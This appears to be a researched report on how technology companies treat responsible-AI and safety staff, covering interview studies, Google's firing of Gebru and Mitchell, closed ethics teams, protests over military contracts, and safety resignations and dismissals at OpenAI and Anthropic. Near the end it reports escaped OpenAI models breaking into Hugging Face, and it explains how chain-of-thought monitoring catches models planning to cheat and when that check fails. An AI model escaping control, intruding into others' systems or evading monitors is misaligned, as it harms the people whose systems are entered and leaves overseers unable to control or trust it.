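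Overruling a responsible-AI specialist is not always negligent. AI summaries of job applications, for example, might be fairer, even with a fault, than a tired recruiter skimming 200 applications. Several people in the study thought that product managers should make the final decision because they must weigh the benefits to users against the risks. Others argued that nobody can foresee every problem, so it can be reasonable to release a new product if the company clearly labels it as experimental. Ethics staff often knew little about how product teams had reached their decisions, so their accounts are better evidence that a concern went unaddressed than of why.

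### Persuasion without authority

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) describes how staff who cannot order a change try to persuade others to make it. The study draws on interviews with 22 people who saw themselves as advocates for responsible AI, 16 of them at one large technology company. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject during their ordinary work.

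Many of the advocates tried not to sound like ethics specialists. Some avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design, or asked a team to imagine what might go wrong over the next year. One told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a safeguard, so the team saw responsible AI as something it already did. Another showed executives a table of 50 practices, all rated at the lowest of three levels and marked in red. When the executives asked how to reach the next level, the advocate told them how many people and how much time it would take.

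Responsible-AI (RAI) advocates can fail to persuade colleagues even with a good argument. One advocate worked with managers on a presentation about why customers cared about a particular goal, but an executive took it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist. Product staff sometimes saw advocates as obstacles, and one advocate had heard a colleague worry that "the RAI people will not be happy".

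Formal rules made the advocates' work easier. One advocate described a review committee that set a minimum standard products had to meet before release. Even so, many avoided invoking the rules when they had other options. One compared company policy to a hammer and said it was best to start by tapping the nail gently, presumably because an advocate who forces a team to comply may need its help later.

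The work was tiring, and much of it was unpaid. Some advocates saved their energy by working mainly with coworkers who already cared. Ali and colleagues had earlier found ethics workers giving up on indifferent teams. As a result, the product teams least interested in preventing harm may also get the least help with it.

Duran and colleagues think that companies will need advocates even after they adopt formal policies, because people will still have to judge how a policy's principles apply to each product. A company can reasonably rely on persuasion for these difficult judgements, but persuasion is a poor way to decide whether to test a product at all, because the decision then depends on who happens to be in the meeting.

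### What has won staff and money

Regulation appears to be the most effective argument. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that overrides any disagreement among executives. Some companies had created teams to document their models or make the delivery of advertisements fairer. Deng and colleagues found that companies often prepare for laws before they come into force by writing policies and assigning staff.

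But legal work can crowd out other work. One interviewee had worked on making AI decisions easier to understand until the team switched to compliance, and felt that the team now served the company and the regulators more than the users. Some rules also obstruct the work they are meant to encourage. Companies may need to know people's sex or race to test for discrimination, but the law can forbid them to collect or use that information. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees got around this by recording people's pronouns.

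Vague laws create a different risk, because companies can help decide what counts as compliance. Deng and colleagues cite research on how employers responded to American anti-discrimination law. Employers set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good practice, even where little had changed for workers. The researchers think the same may already be happening with responsible AI.

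Customer demand can also win support. Two recent studies in the review found that work on explaining AI decisions got more backing once customers visibly asked for it. Wang and colleagues' interviewees in healthcare and finance put particular weight on customers' trust. But the customer may not be the person at risk. In the job-application example, the recruiter pays for the tool and may never notice what the summaries leave out, while the applicant loses the interview. Small groups of users have a similar problem. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because it was too small a share of the platform to affect its main goals.

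Advocates also argue that responsible AI pays in the long run, because fixing a fault early is usually cheaper than rebuilding a product after a scandal. A smaller company that cannot afford to compete on the largest models may also be able to compete on trust. But buyers can't easily check whether a company is as responsible as it claims. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can advertise it without doing much.

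The long-run argument also fails whenever harm reduction really does cost money. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if there was no near-term legal risk and the cost to the product was high. Wang and colleagues' interviewees said they had more resources when the economy was good and fewer when it was bad, although products are no less likely to cause harm in a recession.

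### How far to trust the interviews

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI usually care about it, and specialists in most fields think their own work deserves more money. The researchers' questions may also encourage criticism. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, and people asked about barriers will describe some. The figure of more than 120 studies therefore partly reflects what researchers chose to ask. It also counts papers, so it doesn't measure what share of companies neglect the work or how badly they neglect it.

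Fear biases the results in the other direction, and may explain some of the refusals that Ali and colleagues met. Duran and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have left out some topics and people. The employees with the worst experiences may be the least free to describe them, or may have left the industry. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

Most of the studies also give only the responsible-AI staff's side of their negotiations with product teams. A product manager might say that the ethics team raised a vague worry three days before launch, proposed no fix and had been wrong twice before. Researchers could check by interviewing both sides about the same launch and comparing their accounts with the written record. They have rarely been able to watch people do their jobs; only three of the 161 studies used this method, called contextual inquiry.

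The participants also don't represent AI workers worldwide. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the United States, saying in one place that about 80% of the studies included Americans and in another that 38% recruited there. With either figure, most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

Most of the studies are also about older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants, and few are about generative AI. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where most of the evidence about staff opinion comes from surveys and open letters. The interviews therefore reveal little about safety teams. American policy has also changed since Duran and colleagues collected their data, when it was favourable to responsible AI. They note that companies may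 behave differently in another political climate.

Five of the nine reviewers have ties to Microsoft, and all nine have published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work. Two of the advocacy study's three authors also work at Microsoft, and most of their interviewees were colleagues. Microsoft employees have a reason to emphasise progress, though researchers who specialise in responsible AI also have a reason to say that the field needs more support.

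Even with these weaknesses, the complaint that responsible-AI work gets low priority is hard to dismiss. Many separate research teams heard it over six years, from people in different jobs and countries, so a few bad employers can't explain it. The six people Duran and colleagues interviewed outside the main company described problems very similar to the ones employees described inside it. The most convincing parts are specific facts that an employee would know and a company could check, such as when the ethics team first saw a product, whether it could test the real version, and who made the final decision. The interviews are much weaker evidence about harm, because almost none of the studies checked whether anyone got hurt after a recommendation was rejected.

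## Firings, layoffs and protests at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

In a few disputes between technology companies and their staff, names, dates and internal emails became public, so outsiders can check at least part of each side's account, which is usually impossible with anonymous interviews. The best documented of these disputes began at Google in November 2020.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

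Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in the company's research division. Their main job was research, but they also tried to change products, and *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes several successes. After the team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies used male pronouns for engineers, Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The team developed "model cards", similar to those Microsoft now publishes, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling far less restricted services. Google didn't regularly assign engineers to this work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

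In autumn 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text and now power chatbots. The title compares them to parrots because they repeat patterns of language without knowing what the words imply.

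MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) sets out the draft paper's four main concerns about large language models. Training them used a lot of electricity. The training text was too large for anyone to check, so it would include racist and sexist language. Companies were spending on ever larger models when they could have studied systems that learn from smaller, carefully chosen data. Fluent text could also mislead people. For example, in 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. The draft reported no new experiments, and one academic who read it thought it "middle of the road".

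In November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru a week to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru heard the objections only when her manager, Samy Bengio, read them aloud from a document he had been told not to send her. The unnamed reviewers thought the paper was too bleak and wrote that Google had designed its own language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

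Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces that email and one by Gebru. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He acknowledged that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. The two accounts can both be true, since a draft can circulate widely and still enter formal review late.

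Dean's scientific objection had some basis. The draft repeated an estimate that one way of training a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. In April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and other researchers calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. But they published this months after Google ordered the paper's withdrawal, and authors normally fix such a problem by revising the paper. The draft cited 128 works, including some on making models more efficient and measuring their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

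On 1 December, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after preparing her team. The same day, she wrote to a mailing list for women in the research lab, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that made no difference. Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, partly because of the email to the mailing list.

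Google says Gebru resigned, but she says Google fired her. She had threatened to leave at a later date, and only if Google refused her conditions. Google chose an earlier date, for a stated reason unrelated to her offer. "Fired" is therefore the more accurate word, though her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity.

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's removal. She ran a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports the company's statement that she broke its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both explanations could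 be true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule in order to get rid of a critic. It would help to know how Google treats employees who copy similar files but have never criticised it.

There are several theories about why Google reacted so strongly to a mild paper. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, the company's main businesses. Others suspected that rival responsible-AI groups at Google thought Gebru's team was intruding on their work. Gebru had also clashed with managers and colleagues over the treatment of women and Black employees, and a colleague described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm". We can't tell from the emails how much each of these mattered.

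### Google's teams since 2021

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021) presents the centre as a way to make sure the company develops AI responsibly. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's departure with more sensitivity. He also promised researchers firmer guidance, which in practice meant lawyers and product teams would have more say over papers on sensitive or commercial subjects. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had edited a paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology.

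In May 2021, Croak promised to double the number of people researching AI ethics to 200. Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reports that Google would not give staff numbers, a budget or a timetable. Croak said the teams were still growing, but Alex Hanna, who had recently left the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

Google had merged five or six groups into Croak's organisation, and its head of product, Tulsee Doshi, said this gave the work clearer leadership and more visibility. But Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the organisation, said that other parts of Google didn't have to get ethics reviews from it, and that a product team he failed to persuade would carry on anyway. Even so, he thought Google was "heading in the right direction" and that a few teams, including YouTube's, did seek reviews.

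Google has repeatedly reorganised its responsible-AI work since then. Early in 2024 it broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed internal projects against the company's AI principles. The team's founder left and 90% of its members moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. That April, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

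In February 2026, DeepMind had its own vice-president for responsibility, Helen King. She wrote *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) with Google's vice-president for trust and safety. Google (2026) described a forum at DeepMind that reviews new models and approves their release, and separate reviews for applications that use those models.

In August 2026, news emerged that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some people inside Google worried that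 the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access.

Pichai's argument from 2024 counts against this move, because the move takes risk assessors further from the people who build the models. They will no longer report to executives whose job is to release Gemini, but global affairs also has a reason to prefer reassuring findings, because it has to defend Google to governments. The effect will depend on whether the team still gets each model well before release and whether the launch forum still has to listen to the team.

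### Teams closed at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Google kept moving its teams around. Between September 2022 and November 2023, three other companies closed theirs.

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers and ethicists who advised product groups on possible harms. It reportedly helped persuade the Facebook Dating team not to let users filter potential partners by race. In September 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded the Responsible Innovation team. Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere at the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs.

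Twitter's team studied the company's own algorithms and published unflattering results. In 2021 it found that the program that cropped photos for users' feeds slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using it. The team then offered prizes to outsiders who found other biases in the program. It also found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it examined. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including all but one member of this team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, but he did not explain who would take over the audits. In March 2023, Twitter published part of the code for its ranking algorithm, which outsiders could inspect, but they still lacked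 the data to repeat the team's studies.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and Ethics and Society showed product teams how to apply them. In October 2022, a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people, mostly through transfers. In a leaked recording of a meeting about the change, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was not disappearing but "evolving", with more of the work going to product teams. The remaining members found it hard to carry out their plans, and Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023.

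One of Ethics and Society's last disputes concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned in a memo that the tool could copy living artists' styles and that those artists could lose work as a result. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Former members said Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting their suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

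In May 2023 Microsoft said that 129 people were working on responsible AI full time and more than 200 others had it as a core part of their jobs. Its central Office of Responsible AI still exists in 2026. But Microsoft closed the small group that helped designers put the central rules into practice, and nobody outside the company can tell how well the product teams replaced that help.

In November 2023, Meta closed its Responsible AI team, which it had formed in 2019. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had already shrunk in a reorganisation earlier that year. It reportedly had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could implement anything.

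In 2025, leaked documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. That October, it cut jobs in the department that carried out these reviews and told staff that, because of automated checks, it needed fewer people. Twitter, now called X, became part of Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026.

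### Protests over military and government customers

Gebru's team and the teams that were closed had the job of reducing harm. Most employees who protested against military contracts had other jobs, and they objected to who was using the technology as well as how it worked.

Google and Amazon have a contract worth about $1.2 billion, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 within a week, by the protesters' count. The company said those fired had disrupted work and prevented colleagues from entering parts of the buildings, and that it had confirmed each person's involvement. The organisers said Google had fired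 some people who had only watched or talked to the protesters, and they complained to the federal labour board.

Two days after the sit-ins, Pichai ended his memo on the reorganisation by telling staff that Google was "a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He did not mention the protest. Google said Nimbus was not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work, and it kept the contract.

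Microsoft faced similar protests. On 4 April 2025, two employees interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations to accuse it of helping Israel's military in Gaza. Microsoft fired one of them, saying she had sought publicity and maximum disruption when she could have raised her concerns with a manager. The other had already given notice, and Microsoft made her resignation effective immediately. In May, the company said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. But it admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers.

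On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired two employees who had taken part, citing serious breaches of its policies. It fired two more over other protests on its campus. On 25 September, Smith announced that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

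Microsoft's decision shows that outside pressure can change what a company does, even when the change hurts its business somewhat. It's unclear how much the protesters contributed. Smith credited the *Guardian* report, and the timing supports him. More than a year of petitions and disruption had led to a review that found no problem, whereas the report led to a new investigation within days. But the journalists had relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources that included people inside the company. Employees may therefore have had more influence by giving reporters specific facts than by occupying an office. The protests could also have made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story.

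The change was also narrow, because Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the story appeared. If the surveillance continued elsewhere, the change ended Microsoft's part in it but did not reduce it.

Google may have had less freedom to do the same. *The Guardian* later reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from cutting off Israeli government bodies, even if those bodies break the companies' usual terms of service. If so, Google gave up the option of cutting off service in response to later evidence when it signed the contract, and staff would have needed to press the company before then.

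Quieter methods have also had little success at Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how a former employee spent months asking well-known researchers to take a stand on military AI. Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but nearly all the others declined to act. In May 2026, DeepMind employees voted to unionise and asked Google to recognise their unions. They had begun organising the year before, partly because Google had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

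### Retaliation or low priority

A company retaliates when it punishes people for objecting. It can also close a team simply because it would rather spend the money on something else. Both can weaken efforts to reduce harm, but showing retaliation requires different evidence from showing a change in spending priorities.

The timing of a firing is weak evidence of retaliation, because an angry employee may object and break a rule in the same week. An unusual procedure is better evidence. In Gebru's case, Google used an anonymous review, which her manager had to read aloud, and demanded that she withdraw her paper when a revision would normally be enough. Someone senior probably wanted to stop the paper. But Google may have removed her for another reason, because she had also just attacked the company's record on diversity in front of hundreds of colleagues. Punishing her for that would also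 be serious, but it would be weaker evidence of how Google treats warnings about AI.

In late 2019, Google fired four employees who had been active in workplace protests, saying they had looked at and shared information outside the scope of their jobs. The federal labour board investigated and, in December 2020, accused Google of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism" (Fortune, 2020). This was a formal accusation, not a verdict, but it came from officials who had examined the evidence and had more power than journalists to demand documents and question witnesses. The accusation did not concern Gebru, whose dispute with Google became public the same week.

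The sit-ins are weaker evidence of retaliation against criticism itself, because almost any employer would discipline people who occupied an executive's office, whatever their cause. The claim that Google fired bystanders is more serious, because they would have broken no rule. American labour law also protects employees who act together over their working conditions more clearly than those who object to a customer. A company can have good grounds for firing a protester who turns out to be right. Microsoft fired employees in August for how they protested, then acted on part of their complaint in September.

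Nothing public suggests that executives closed teams to punish anyone, so the more important question is whether the closures were part of general layoffs. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would cut 10,000 jobs, just under 5% of its workforce. That might explain why it closed the Ethics and Society team, which had seven members left, but not why the team had shrunk from about 30 people three months earlier. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team two months before its first mass layoff, which cut 13% of its staff. Managers at both companies acted before the general cuts, although they may have known that cuts were coming.

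Twitter laid off about 50% of its employees in November 2022, but its trust and safety department, which enforces the rules on what users post, lost only about 15%, according to the department's head at the time. The algorithmic ethics team lost nearly everyone. Twitter's new managers could evidently protect staff they thought they needed, and they did not include the ethics team.

However, a company can close a whole small team with only a small cut to its staff. A company that cut 5% of its staff by closing one in twenty small teams at random would have a one in twenty chance of closing its ethics team. Four closures at three companies in 15 months are harder to explain by chance, but reporters look for closed ethics teams and rarely write about the ones that survive. Companies that never had an ethics team don't get this coverage, even if they do less to prevent harm than Microsoft did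 after March 2023.

None of these cases includes a measurement of how much harm the products did before and after the team left. Twitter's case would be the easiest to check, because the team had published its methods for measuring bias in the ranking algorithm. Outside researchers could repeat those measurements on X today, but they would need the company's cooperation or a large budget, because X ended free access to its data in 2023.

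## Resignations and dismissals over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

The staff who clashed with Google and Microsoft mostly objected to bias, military customers or harm to artists. Most of those who have left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety worried instead that the companies would lose control of very capable models. Anthropic was itself founded by people who left OpenAI, citing concerns about its governance, according to the television station ABC15.

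Since then, safety staff have left both companies, and several have publicly explained why. Some described things they had seen at work, such as a shortage of computing power. Others made forecasts about the technology, but it is less clear that working at a frontier lab makes people good at forecasting.

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of the company, and Jan Leike, a specialist in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They announced their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

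Sutskever made no complaint when he left OpenAI, and wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI. A month later he co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Outsiders often count him among those who resigned over safety, and he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months before he left.

Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He said that his team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that its research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

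As co-leader of the team, Leike would have known whether it had the computers it needed. He was less well placed to judge other teams' safety work, such as testing ChatGPT for misuse before a release.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI, had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely, and would accept delays to later models that did not meet its safety standard. They also wrote that nobody had a proven method for developing advanced AI. They did not mention Leike's most specific complaint, the shortage of computing power.

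John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment research and was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. This is some evidence against Leike's account, but Schulman had been in charge for only three months, just after Leike's public criticism, when the company had strong reason to support alignment research.

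In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can), also left, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree, so he didn't mean this as an accusation, and he encouraged other people to apply for jobs there.

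His one real grievance was that OpenAI restricted what its researchers published too tightly, though he thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, had gone further. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Both men's jobs involved writing about such risks, so they knew the publishing rules at first hand. Their accounts resemble Nicholas Carlini's complaint that Google's lawyers had edited his paper on language models.

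### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published his farewell letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

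This alarmed many readers, but Sharma didn't mention any decision, product or manager. He also listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use and one of the first safety cases for an AI system. His letter is good evidence that a well-placed employee felt commercial pressure, but he would have had to give an example to show that Anthropic ever gave in to it.

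Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, made a much narrower charge. She resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she pointed out that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts. She argued that advertising based on those conversations would create "a potential for manipulating users", as quoted by the radio station KFGO.

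Hitzig did not object to advertising as such, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which require clear labels and forbid advertisers to influence the chatbot's answers. She feared that the company would weaken the rules once it depended on advertising revenue. Her prediction was about incentives, like those outside economists make, and she had no special knowledge of what OpenAI would do in the future. People can test it by watching whether OpenAI changes the rules or starts using sensitive conversations to choose advertisements.

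The same week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, whom CNN (2026) describes as one of its top safety executives. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that her objections had played no part. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The public has only these two assertions. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister began to object.

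### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

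Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's view, researchers see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

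Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. In that job he could see closely how quickly models were improving, but he saw much less of safety budgets and launch reviews. He was also at Anthropic only briefly. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had been there for four months. Others say he was there for less time. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he had joined in July and critics who said he had stayed for only six weeks.

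Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This can be consistent with his claim that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. If he thinks that building such systems is reckless under present conditions, then a company could follow all of its own safety rules and still be reckless. His complaint was about the level of risk, whereas Leike's was about whether his team got what it needed.

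Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months too early to receive his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if Anthropic were damaged, but he attacked both companies in the same sentence, so that is an unlikely motive. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about the end of the world.

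Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also backed parts of Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026).

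Hubinger's reply is better evidence than the resignation. If Anthropic had a credible plan for aligning superintelligence, he would be one of the first people to know, and he had nothing obvious to gain by denying it. His 10% figure is much weaker evidence because it is a personal estimate, given without a calculation. He confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone but, contrary to what many people assumed, he did not write that the company was behaving irresponsibly.

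Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Shortly before Coxon resigned, it had promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call for a slowdown, but he wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. The next day he said on CNN that he was mostly on Coxon's side, as paddo reports.

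Anthropic's leaders and Coxon, who had just quit, agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about what a company that believes this should do. Anthropic argues that a careful company should stay in front. Coxon had heard that argument from colleagues and rejected it. Yet his own testimony supports it a little, because the argument fails if the careful company relaxes its rules to keep up, and he had not seen Anthropic do so. But a pretraining researcher might easily miss such a change in four months.

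By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's, although Leike had run a safety team and Coxon had not. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. Some sceptics noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, which suggests that he planned the announcement with reporters. Such planning is normal for someone who wants publicity, and it has no bearing on whether he was right. The speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, later asked him to testify at a hearing on AI safeguards, scheduled for 5 October according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

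### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October, saying the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day.

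All three worked on some of OpenAI's most sensitive safety questions. Wang co-led the programme for writing safety cases. Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate how escaped OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can still monitor what models are thinking, which researchers call chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff or another program can read it to catch a model that is planning to cheat. This check stops working if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, or if a new design lets the model reason in a form nobody can read. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported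 on security concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, evidently based on information from an insider.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page document addressed to the company's safety committees and an advisory council. OpenAI has published only short statements. Three news reports quote these statements and the researchers' posts on X: ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The table compares the two sides.

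| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it happened | Abruptly. A guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. | After a "thorough investigation" | Both sides agree that OpenAI fired them. OpenAI has not published its findings. |
| The Astra article | They were not the source and don't know who was. | No public accusation | Undisclosed |
| Contact with METR | OpenAI told Korbak, orally, that this was why it fired him. Talking to METR was his job. | Has not linked the dismissals to METR | Disputed |
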